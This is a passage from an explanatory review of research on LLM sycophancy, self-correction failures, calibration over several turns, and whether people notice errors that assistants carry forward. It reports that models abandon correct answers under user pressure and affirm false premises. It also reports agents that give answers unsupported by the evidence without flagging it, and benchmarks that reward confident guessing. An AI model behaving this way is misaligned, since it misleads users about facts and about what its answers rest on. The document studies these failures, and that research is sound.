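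But arguments can add to the pressure. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) compared how 13 models responded when users asked for an opinion and when users argued for one. The median share of topics on which a model mirrored the user's view rose from 50.0 per cent when users asked to 78.9 per cent when they argued, though two models resisted. Some of the topics were matters of opinion, on which changing one's view isn't necessarily an error.

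Models also seem to accept false statements more readily when they have little knowledge of the topic. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers repeated false statements to seven models over long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, where users are also least likely to notice an error. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, so the final answer depended on when the conversation ended.

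Two of the Arizona results are hard to interpret. The researchers rated DeepSeek-R1 the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic replies that they couldn't reliably interpret. They also found that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 corrected all their errors when given a second chance. This is encouraging if the models re-examined the question, but a model that reverses every true-or-false answer when someone questions it would also correct all its errors, while making all its right answers wrong. All seven models are now old, and we can't infer from these results how their successors would rank.

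The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them. The UNESCO researchers give a similar explanation, although their experiment measured the models' behaviour, not the effect of training. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that instruction tuning and larger model size can both increase sycophancy, while targeted fine-tuning can partly reduce it.

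### Yielding is not always a fault

The climate test challenged correct answers, so changing an answer could only make it worse. In ordinary use, the user is sometimes right to object. If a model that never changes its answers says that 0.10 M acetic acid has a pH of 1.0, it will repeat the error for the rest of the conversation, even after the user objects.

A little algebra shows how much the balance matters. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability q, and the user objects equally often to right and wrong answers. Let b be the chance that the model abandons a right answer after an objection, and a the chance that it replaces a wrong answer with the right one. Then

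accuracy after an objection = q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a.

Suppose a model's initial accuracy is q, and that when users object, it corrects a fraction a of its wrong answers and gives up a fraction b of its right ones. A model that never yields stays at q. Objections improve accuracy only if (1 − q)a is greater than qb. At q = 0.9, a has to be more than nine times b. A model that gives up a third of its right answers can't meet that condition, because a would have to exceed 1.

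An objection is stronger evidence of an error when the user knows the subject. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. An expert who objects to 80 per cent of the wrong answers and 5 per cent of the right ones would dispute 80 wrong answers and 45 right ones, so a disputed answer would probably be wrong. A user who objects to 20 per cent of both would dispute 20 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so the model would do better to keep its answer. The conversation seldom shows which kind of user is objecting, and anyone can claim to be an expert.

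A single rate of changed answers hides this distinction. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed a test that makes it visible. They gave 11 recent models a question, an earlier answer and one line of objection, then asked for the answer again. In a matched control, they deleted the objection and kept everything else. The effect of an objection is

effect = share of answers changed with the objection − share changed without it.

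Most of Huang and Zhang's published comparisons use 240 moral dilemmas. They chose not to treat the dilemmas' consensus labels as right answers, so the comparisons measure how much models' answers changed, not whether they improved. Models differed in whether a stated opposing opinion or a simple challenge changed their answers more. GPT-5-mini's answers changed 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often after a mild challenge. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed 13.1 points more often after the opposing opinion and 21.7 points more often after the challenge. Averaged over the models, the effects were about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's own answers varied between attempts. This fits the Arizona finding about obscure topics, if models answer less consistently on those topics.

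Huang and Zhang found that, on arithmetic, one model reworked the problem under pressure and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without writing out any work. When they planted a written derivation in a model's earlier reply, the derivation could lead the model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one.

### What should change a model's answer

The difference between those two models suggests that a model should check its answer when a user objects, and let the result decide whether to change it. "I don't think that's right" is a good reason to recalculate the pH of acetic acid. If the recalculation gives 2.87 again, repeating the objection more forcefully adds almost no evidence, because it comes from the same person and contains no new information.

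If the model has given a pH of 1.0 and the user replies that a calibrated meter reads 2.9, the model should treat the reading as new evidence and look for its mistake, because the reading conflicts with the claim that the acid ionises completely. A user who cites the acid constant also gives the model something it can check and use. Pointing to a particular faulty step helps too, since checking one step is often easier than solving the whole problem again. A claim to be a chemist deserves less weight than any of these, though it could justify a more careful check.

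Users have the final word on their own wishes and circumstances, but not on facts such as whether acetic acid is a strong acid. When someone says that they meant a flight after 6 p.m., or that their sodium hydroxide is 0.1 M, the model usually has no better source, so it should accept the correction and revisit every answer that depended on the old premise.

If the user still insists, the model can answer conditionally: "If the acid ionised completely, the pH would be 1.0, but acetic acid ionises only partly." This gives the user the requested calculation without accepting the premise. A plain "You're right, the pH is 1.0" leaves a false statement in the model's own reply, where it can influence later answers.

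## Why the model gives no warning

A model that builds on a false premise could still limit the harm by warning the user. To do so, it has to detect the problem, become less confident in the claim, and tell the user. Each step can fail on its own. In the acetic acid conversation, the model might reread "pH = 1.0" and find no error. It might detect that it had treated the acid as strong but remain just as confident in the answer. Or it might be uncertain whether the acid is strong and still write "the pH is 1.0" without qualification.

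### Noticing errors in descriptions of molecules

Wu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MOLERR2FIX*, tested whether models can find mistakes in chemistry. Chemists marked 1,193 errors in descriptions that language models had written of 525 molecules. The researchers then gave each tested model a flawed description, along with the molecule's structure written as a line of text, and set four tasks:

1. Detection: name which of six types of error the description contains.
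2. Localisation: mark the wrong passage.
3. Explanation: say why a given passage is wrong.
4. Correction: rewrite that passage correctly.

In the paper's illustration, models asked to find errors in a description of a molecule replied that it was accurate. The description identified the molecule as glucose with a sulfate group at position 6, but it is galactose with the sulfate at position 4. Glucose and galactose contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they are different sugars because the group at position 4 points in a different direction. It lies roughly in the plane of the ring in glucose and roughly perpendicular to it in galactose.

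The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Detection | Localisation | Explanation | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.6 | 31.6 | 20.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 35.4 | 13.7 | 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 48.9 | 24.1 | 43.1 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.5 | 27.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4 | 16.1 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 3.5 |

The detection score (F1) is high only if a model names most of the error types that are present and few that are not. The paper reports 53.5 for o4-mini, but the score calculated from its other figures for that model is 48.9. The localisation score is the share of wrong passages that the model's markings overlapped reasonably well. For the last two tasks, GPT-4o judged whether the model's text meant the same as the chemists'.

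GPT-4o had the most trouble detecting wrong counts (a score of 12.7) and wrong positions (7.9), such as the misplaced sulfate. A description with a wrong number reads as smoothly as a correct one, and the model has to work through the structure to find the mistake.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. The descriptions contain 2.27 errors on average, so a model that named all six types every time could score about 55, and only Grok-3 did better. Every description contains an error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would object to a correct one. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But errors are easier to notice in the test than in a conversation, because the model is told to look for them. In a conversation, users usually don't ask it to look, and the mistake is in the model's own text.

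### The self-correction blind spot

To find out whether it matters whose text the error is in, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds, "The answer is 3." In the other, the user only asks the question, and the model's own reply begins with "The answer is 3." In the paper's example, the model corrected the user but let its own reply stand. Tsui measures the difference as

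blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

If a model reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time when the user makes the mistake and 20 per cent when the mistake is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 20/80, or 75 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few proprietary models on which the test could be run. Ignorance can't explain why the models failed to correct their own mistakes, because they corrected the same mistakes when the user made them. This agrees with the snowballing experiment, in which GPT-4 rejected most of its own false claims when asked about them separately.

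The two versions differ in more than authorship, however. After a user's message containing the error, the model starts a new reply, which is a natural place to object, but to correct an error in its own reply, it has to change course partway through. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of authorship. In a later turn of a real conversation, the old mistake is still labeled as the model's, but the model starts a new reply, so the blind spot could be smaller.

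The figure also comes from planted mistakes. When Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. They were therefore able to recognise at least that share of their errors. They may not have known that the rest were wrong, in which case attributing those errors to someone else would not have produced a warning.

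Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to train chat models. In five collections for ordinary assistants, the typical reply contains no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical reply contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with. Since every problem contained a mistake, these results don't show how often the same measures would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

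Tsui also changed two small models' hidden states without changing the text, a kind of causal test that the search for an internal trap lacked. Tsui compared a model's state after an error in its own reply with its state after the same error in the user's message, then shifted the first state towards the second. Both models corrected more of their own errors, while a shift in a random direction generally did little. Whether a model corrects a statement therefore depends partly on how it represents the speaker. The word "Wait" barely moved the models' states in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

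### Evidence that agents collect but don't use

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, concluded that self-correction works in tasks where reliable outside feedback is available, but the model still has to use that feedback. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents use feedback when they run their own experiments. They built agents on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B and ran them more than 25,000 times in eight fields, most of them in chemistry or materials science. In one task, an agent had to identify the metal ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents, testing flame colours and measuring pH in a simulated laboratory, with a limited sample.

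To analyse the reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step of a run as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment, and link steps that depended on one another. Its labels agreed with human experts' 95.7 per cent of the time on a sample of 25 runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the researchers analysed 619 runs this way. In 68 per cent of them, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 53 per cent it made a claim that it never tested, and in 71 per cent it never updated a belief. In only 26 per cent did it revise a belief because evidence had refuted it.

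These figures don't measure how often an agent kept a belief that its own results had refuted. A run counts towards the 68 per cent if the agent left even one result unused, and an agent that was right from the start has nothing to revise. Ignoring a result is also evidently not always harmful. Unused results were most common, at 82 per cent of runs, in routine work such as setting up simulations, where the agents performed well if they had enough guidance. The rate was 60 per cent in tasks that required testing hypotheses, where the agents did worse. To measure how often agents keep refuted beliefs, one would count only the runs in which a result contradicted a stated hypothesis and find the share in which the agent then revised that hypothesis.

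Ríos-García and colleagues also started new runs with steps copied from earlier ones. In routine tasks, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results, while steps from a failed run did little harm. In tasks such as identifying ions, the agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. A good start wasn't enough, so their failures can't all have come from an early error.

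### Calibration and doubt over several turns

A model that hasn't found a mistake can still indicate that it is unsure. Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds or says it is and how often it is right. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers. It claims to be 90 per cent sure of 60 of them and gets 45 right, which is 75 per cent. It claims to be 60 per cent sure of the other 40 and gets 22 right, which is 55 per cent. The usual measure, expected calibration error, averages the gaps according to the number of answers in each group:

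(60/100) × |75 − 90| + (40/100) × |55 − 60| = 9 + 2 = 11 percentage points.

Good calibration alone doesn't produce useful warnings. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and assigns 70 per cent confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check. The model's confidence also has to be lower for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), copies of a model debated whether evidence supported a claim, and their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Answers given with 60 to 70 per cent confidence were right 62.9 per cent of the time, but those given with 90 per cent or more were right only about 58 per cent of the time. Early confidence also mostly persisted, as confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with confidence in the first and only 0.10 with being right.

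A model can become more confident without any new reason to. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), ten models held 60 debates of three rounds each and privately rated their chances of winning. The average rating rose from 72.9 to 83 per cent, although only one side can win. When models debated identical copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50 per cent, their ratings still rose from 50.0 to 57.1. The size of the increase may differ in ordinary conversations, where an assistant usually has no side to defend.

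Pressure from the user can make calibration worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked three small models trivia questions and then tried to persuade them to change their answers. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence rose from 22.0 to 41.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 43.6 to 58.2 for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 26.4 to 30.9 for Gemma 2 9B, though Gemma's error fell slightly on another set of questions. Llama gave up right answers far more often than it corrected wrong ones, and its confidence didn't fall along with its accuracy.

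A model can also state high confidence when other measures show that it is unsure. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues had models guess an object or a city from clues given one turn at a time. The first clues fit many answers, so confidence should start low and rise. In the object game, only 33.9 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's guesses were right, and its stated confidence was 59.6 points away from its accuracy on average, so it must have stated roughly 90 per cent confidence most of the time. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 67.8 points. But when the researchers asked the smaller model the same question repeatedly and used the share of matching answers as its confidence, the gap was only 18.1 points. Its answers varied a good deal between attempts, and its stated confidence didn't reflect this.

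In the city game, the researchers also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether the clues so far were enough to show that its guess was the only correct answer. The probability the model gave to "yes" was much closer to its accuracy than its stated confidence was, and this probability tended to rise as clues arrived. Asking the same question might reveal premature answers like the one in the snowball problem.

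Seeing its own earlier answer can also make a model more confident. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. It changed its answer in 32.5 per cent of cases when the researchers hid its first answer, and in 13.1 per cent when they left it visible. It never changed a visible answer when the advice was neutral. The visible answer added no information about the city, yet it raised the model's confidence, which the researchers measured from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The model could therefore be too sure of an early mistake that nobody had challenged. It also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it, so it could abandon a right answer too quickly when someone objected.

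Most of these measurements come from small or older models. They show how confidence can go wrong over several turns, but the problem may be larger or smaller in current systems.

### Doubt that doesn't change the answer

Evidence suggests that current models don't always qualify their answers when they notice a problem. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave agents 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, with data files that contained the evidence. They then removed that evidence and asked again. One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The researchers had deleted the correct gene, PECAM1, from the data. In one run, the agent noted that PECAM1 was missing and chose it anyway, as "the only option left".

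In 35 per cent of the runs without evidence, agents running on Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 reported that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the original answer. In the other 65 per cent they gave no such warning, although every run required them to state whether the data supported their answer. Their answers were usually right, because the models already knew the biology and could answer 83 per cent of the questions without data. These runs therefore contain few false premises, but a user who saw only the answer would believe that it came from the data.

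Zhang and Li also reversed the evidence so that it pointed to a different answer. The agents kept the old answer in 30 per cent of runs, mostly without mentioning any conflict. Asking these agents directly revealed doubt that their answers didn't show. Only 13 per cent claimed that the data fully supported them, compared with 84 per cent of those that followed the new evidence.

In an older study from chemistry teaching, Uçar and colleagues gave 40 misleading or incomplete prompts to GPT-3.5, and 23 produced a faulty reply. Asked about an invented "Henderson theory" of covalent bonding, the model confidently supplied a full name for its author, a date of 1916 and an account of how electrons pair up. A correct explanation would contain the same kinds of detail. In another case, the user wanted a 10 M solution of table salt, which is more than water can dissolve. The model warned that this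 was impractical and suggested 1 M, but it gave instructions for 10 M when the user insisted.

A chemist recorded whether each prompt had misled the model, but not how confident the reply sounded. The study therefore gives examples of wrong answers in a confident tone but doesn't measure how often right and wrong answers differ in tone. The researchers also wrote the prompts to cause mistakes, so 23 out of 40 isn't an error rate for ordinary questions, even for a model as old as GPT-3.5.

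### Whether tests reward guessing

One explanation for missing warnings is that developers train and compare models with tests that reward guesses. Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right expects p points if it guesses and none if it admits doubt, so it should always guess. Developers who select models by such scores will favour the ones that answer firmly. A penalty of k points for each wrong answer changes this:

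expected score for answering = p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only when p > k / (1 + k). With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent sure.

Zhang and Li's experiment shows that a real test can reward answers in this way. The Claude agents still got 77 per cent of the credit when the evidence was removed. When the evidence was reversed, in almost nine out of ten comparisons an agent that followed the new data scored lower than one that ignored it. Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" more than halved the credit for answers without evidence and didn't lower accuracy on the original data, so the agents could admit doubt when the format allowed it. The sharded test has a similar flaw because it gives no credit for stating an assumption.

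However, these results concern how tests score a finished model, and they don't show that such scores made the model behave this way. The main problem with the argument is that a penalty can only encourage a model to admit doubt it has. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of every answer, right or wrong. With a penalty of three points it will answer everything, and with a penalty of five it will answer nothing, because the threshold is then 83 per cent. Neither penalty separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If the model in the acetic acid conversation is certain that the acid is strong, it will say so under any scoring rule of this kind.

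Tsui's results also suggest another cause, too few examples of correction in training, because extra training on such examples reduced the blind spot without any change to how tests score guesses. Both causes could contribute, since a model needs to recognise its errors before a scoring rule can reward it for admitting them. One could measure the effect of scoring directly by training two copies of a model on the same questions, penalising wrong answers in only one of them, and comparing how often each flags a false premise in later turns.

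### Whether visible reasoning would reveal the assumption

Users can sometimes read a reasoning model's intermediate thinking, which can expose a hidden premise. In the physical therapy example, the invented insurance appeared in the model's text before it affected the answer. The agent that chose PECAM1 had written that the gene was missing. Ríos-García and colleagues could find ignored results and untested claims only because their agents explained their steps.

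But a written explanation may leave out what determined the answer. Most of Zhang and Li's agents that kept an answer despite contrary evidence didn't mention the conflict. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, whose work Science News describes, compares reasoning models to someone who makes sounds of effort on the phone to a fitness trainer without exercising. Research by him and others found that models trained on nonsensical steps could still reach right answers, and that models could write correct steps and then give a wrong answer. Zhang and Li also argue that two agents could produce exactly the same text and answer, yet only one would change its answer if the evidence changed. As in tracing an error, only a rerun with something changed can distinguish them.

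What readers notice also depends on what they are checking for. Zhang and Li gave Claude Opus 5.5 the original answer key and asked it to grade condensed records of the agents' work on the reversed data. About 12 per cent of the time, it preferred an agent that followed the evidence over one that ignored it. When they told it to judge whether the answer rested on the data, that share rose to more than 70 per cent for the same records.

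In the acetic acid conversation, a reader could see the false premise if the reasoning included "acetic acid is a strong acid, so the hydrogen ion concentration is 0.10 M", but not if it went straight to −log(0.10). Even seeing the premise would help only a reader who knew that acetic acid is weak, or who thought to check.

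## Why people who do not know the subject miss the error

A chemist could catch the error in the first reply of the acetic acid conversation. Someone who doesn't know the subject has to judge each reply by whether it sounds expert, agrees with earlier replies, and gets the arithmetic right, and an error carried forward from an earlier reply passes all three checks.

### What a novice can check

Fluent writing is weak evidence of accuracy, because a language model can explain a false claim as smoothly as a true one. Correct arithmetic is better evidence, but the acetic acid conversation contained an error even though its arithmetic was correct.

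Consistency can mislead novices. If a model corrects an early mistake halfway through a conversation, the conversation will contain two different answers. A novice might well trust that conversation less than one in which every reply repeats the error.

Some mistakes are easy to spot without expertise. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined feedback that a language model wrote on statistics exams. For a question with a table about dog and cat owners, the feedback mentioned birds and fishes. Any student who looked back at the question could see the mistake. In six other cases, the feedback left out the fact that Spearman's correlation coefficient is valid for ordinal data, such as grades. A student still learning about the coefficient would find nothing wrong with the explanation. The researchers expect errors of this sort to do more lasting harm, but they didn't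 measure this.

People who are new to a subject can't reliably say how many errors they have met. In *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (2024), most users of an AI tutor for recorded lectures said they had noticed no wrong answers, and none pointed out an error in their messages. Two machine learning experts who reviewed the tutor's answers found some hallucinations. But most of the answers were sound, and most of the hallucinations were off the lecture's topic without being plainly false, so the users had few clear errors to catch.

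### Counting the same evidence five times

A run of consistent answers can make users much surer of a premise than they should be. Suppose a user gives the premise a 90 per cent chance of being right and then sees five follow-up answers that fit it. How much each answer should change the user's confidence depends on its likelihood ratio:

LR = P(answer | premise true) / P(answer | premise false).

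A ratio of 2 means that the answer is twice as likely if the premise is true. To combine several answers, the user converts the starting confidence to odds and multiplies by each ratio in turn. If the user treats all five answers as independent evidence with a ratio of 2, then

odds at the start = 90 / 10 = 9,
odds after five answers = 9 × 2⁵ = 288,
confidence = 288 / 289 ≈ 99.7 per cent.

The user now puts the risk of a false premise at 1 in 289, when it was 1 in 10 at the start.

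But if the model took the premise as given each time, it would have written the same five answers whether the premise was true or false. Each ratio is then 1, the odds stay at 9, and the user's confidence should stay at 90 per cent.

Real conversations can fall between these extremes, since a model sometimes flags its mistake. Let c be the chance that it flags a false premise in any one reply, and suppose that it never flags a true one. An answer without a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1 / (1 − c). For the ratio to be 2, the model would have to flag a false premise half the time. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini tried to correct users' false equations only about one time in ten when not asked to. At that rate, the odds after five answers without a flag would be 9 / 0.9⁵ ≈ 15.2, and the user's confidence should rise only to about 94 per cent. Even this is probably too high,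 because a model that fails to flag a mistake once is likely to fail again for the same reason.

Researchers call this kind of double-counting correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a person who treats their own information and an AI's advice as independent when the two overlap, and so takes their agreement as corroboration. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), the more a person trusts the AI, the more weight they give to its share of the duplicated evidence. Under some conditions, people in this model decide better if they trust the AI less than its accuracy deserves, although they still count the same evidence twice. Both papers are theoretical and consider one person combining their own evidence with one piece of advice. They support the logic of the five answers but can't show how many chat users reason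 this way.

Separate advisers can also agree on a wrong answer if they tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of AI advisers. With 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them get a question wrong is about 1 in 20 million if their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 70. Replies in a single conversation depend on one another even more directly.

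### Engineering students and solutions by GPT-5.1

People with some training in a subject can be good at catching wrong answers, at least when someone asks them to look. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, a paper for the American Society for Engineering Education, tested 38 students. They first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 46 multiple-choice questions, 100 times each. It was right in 76.25 per cent of the trials on mechanics and 57.12 per cent of those on electricity and magnetism. On some questions it nearly always chose the same wrong option, so a student who checked one of those answers by asking again would usually have got the same mistake.

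The students then judged four of its solutions, each with a chosen option and a short explanation. Two were right and two were wrong.

| Solution | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students therefore accepted wrong solutions in 7.9 per cent of cases and rejected right ones in 21.1 per cent. One sentence in the paper's results reverses this comparison, but the counts are clear. The paper also concludes that engineering students don't reliably detect wrong solutions, which is too harsh given that they did so in 92.1 per cent of cases.

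Overreliance means accepting a model's answer when it is wrong. Rejecting a right answer is the opposite mistake, and a single accuracy score does not distinguish the two. Suppose these students used an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 answers, they would accept about 8 of the 100 wrong ones and reject about 190 of the 900 right ones. They would seldom carry an error forward, but two-thirds of their rejections would be mistaken.

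Most students were highly confident in their judgements, whether right or wrong, and they were highly confident in several of the six cases where they accepted a wrong solution. Students who used AI more often had lower scores (a correlation of −0.364), as did those who felt more confident about detecting hallucinations (−0.301, which could be chance). Heavy users may mostly have been too suspicious rather than too ready to accept wrong answers, because the score counted every correct judgement and 16 of the 22 misjudgements were rejections of right solutions.

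Deutsch and Oca set out to learn whether coursework made a difference, but they report no result. Every participant had taken or was taking a course in at least one of the two subjects, so the sample included few real novices. Before showing students the solutions, Deutsch and Oca also asked them how well they could detect AI hallucinations. This may have made the students more suspicious than users in an ordinary conversation, who get no such hint. That suspicion would explain both the high detection rate and the rejected right answers.

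### Novices with an assistant that agrees with them

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew less and worked on a harder problem. The 24 participants were undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts. Each had to repair two programs, one that predicted which people had high incomes and one that predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four faults in each program, such as splitting the data without shuffling it first.

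For each program, participants wrote down what they thought was wrong, took a quiz about it, worked on the program with a chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes, and took the quiz again. They used a different chatbot for each program, and the researchers varied the order. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Another model, which had the solutions, read each message and listed the user's misconceptions. Both chatbots received this list, but the researchers told only one to support the user's beliefs.

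With the less sycophantic chatbot, participants achieved on average 49.3 per cent of the possible improvement in the program's F1 score, a measure of how well it identifies the right cases without false alarms. With the more sycophantic one, they achieved 4.8 per cent, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from no improvement. Results varied widely between people with both chatbots.

The quiz results suggest why. Participants rated 12 statements from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They became less sure of their wrong beliefs and surer of the truth overall with the less sycophantic chatbot, but not with the other one. The number of statements they got right did not differ significantly between the two chatbots, so sycophancy mainly affected how strongly they believed things.

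Participants expressed misconceptions about equally often to both chatbots and relied on both to a similar degree, but the advice they received differed. They overrelied on the sycophantic chatbot in 47.4 per cent of interactions and on the other in only 3 per cent. One participant asked a question that rested on a misconception and received code for an irrelevant fix. The participant took this as a sign of being on the right track and spent several more turns trying to get the code to run. This looks very much like a carried error that began with the user.

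Seventeen of the 24 participants didn't notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone. On average, participants rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. They reported less improvement in their programs after using the sycophantic one, but some blamed themselves. One thought the chatbot had done badly because their own questions were uninformed.

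One participant made the opposite mistake. They believed that a program wasn't overfitting (fitting its training data too closely), ignored the less sycophantic chatbot's correction, and afterwards rated that chatbot as unreliable because it had contradicted their belief.

The experiment probably exaggerates the contrast between ordinary assistants, because the researchers had instructed one chatbot to agree, while the other used a diagnosis by a model that knew the solutions. The study also had no group of experts, so it can't show how much knowledge protects people. Failing to notice that a chatbot is too agreeable is also somewhat different from failing to notice a wrong answer. Sycophancy did less harm to participants who used chatbots often, which is at odds with Deutsch and Oca's study. But one study had 24 participants and the other had 38, too few to conclude much about experience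 from either.

### Length, references and the sound of expertise

People with academic training are still influenced by how an answer is presented. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had three members of their research team rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two more members rated the same answers and then analysed the evaluators' judgements. The questions came in three rounds, with ten about real events, seven about everyday problems, and six designed to mislead.

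The evaluators tended to give credit for long answers and many references, even when the references were irrelevant or broken. Gemini answered a question about the rights of bus passengers in 1,551 words, and LeChat answered it in 386. The analysts thought the length and references of Gemini's answer created an illusion of validity, and the evaluators didn't always object to it. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. One gave a DeepSeek answer about a journey to a meeting the lowest mark for relevance, another gave it an average mark, and the third gave it the highest.

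One misleading question was about changes to a nonexistent UNESCO charter on AI education. LeChat described the charter's supposed adoption in May 2025. Gemini replied that there was no such charter but then listed changes to it anyway, and none of the evaluators reported this. A reader who knows that the charter is fictional can see that the list makes no sense, but the details may make the premise seem more credible to other readers.

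Oliveira and colleagues suggest that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. Their design can't establish this, because the questions and the rating forms changed from round to round. They also don't count the errors the evaluators caught and missed. The three evaluators came from the same team, so the study is best read as a set of examples of how presentation can sway a careful reader.

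In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) customised two versions of ChatGPT, running on GPT-5.1, to give wrong answers. They gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, a repository for work outside mainstream science. They instructed both to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream research, and not to give references that led back to viXra. One chatbot covered gravitational waves and the other the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism.

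Two physicists marked the answers out of ten. On the six questions about gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 and the fringe version between 0 and 2. The fringe version's answers included the claim that LIGO, the American gravitational wave observatory, had detected real signals that were not ripples in spacetime. The papers work much like a false premise at the start of a conversation, since the fringe version draws all its answers from them.

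Collins and colleagues argue that lay users couldn't tell the difference, and the non-physicists among them say they couldn't have done so without help. That is plausible, but no lay readers took part, so the study didn't measure how often they could. The two physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and written the questions. The chatbots were following instructions, so their answers show how convincing a wrong account can sound, but not how often one arises by accident.

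The same paper has a smaller example that needs no special instructions. The researchers told several models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked them to write up the discovery for a physics journal. Only one or two of the responses mentioned that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none mentioned that LIGO couldn't have detected such a system. Someone who doesn't know the relevant physics would have no reason to question either number.

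### Trying to check without enough knowledge

Novices often question what a model tells them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments a set of difficult tasks and access to several language models. Of these participants, 83.1 per cent tried to verify what the models told them, and 51.9 per cent expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

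Participants were more accurate overall with the models (over 17 per cent) than with internet search alone (about 5 per cent). Yet on many of the tests, they did worse than the models working alone. They averaged 25.3 per cent on a molecular biology test, where the best model scored 49.2, and 42.2 per cent on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, where the best model scored 60.5. They did better than the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, averaging 27.8 per cent against its 21.1.

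Checking evidently didn't protect these participants well, but the scores can't show why. Some may have rejected right answers, which the researchers think could explain part of the gap. Others may have asked poor questions or believed a weaker model. The comparison is also a little unfair, since nobody could tell the participants in advance which model would do best. The 83.1 per cent figure measures attempts to check, and automated analysis of the participants' written responses can't establish whether those attempts were any good.

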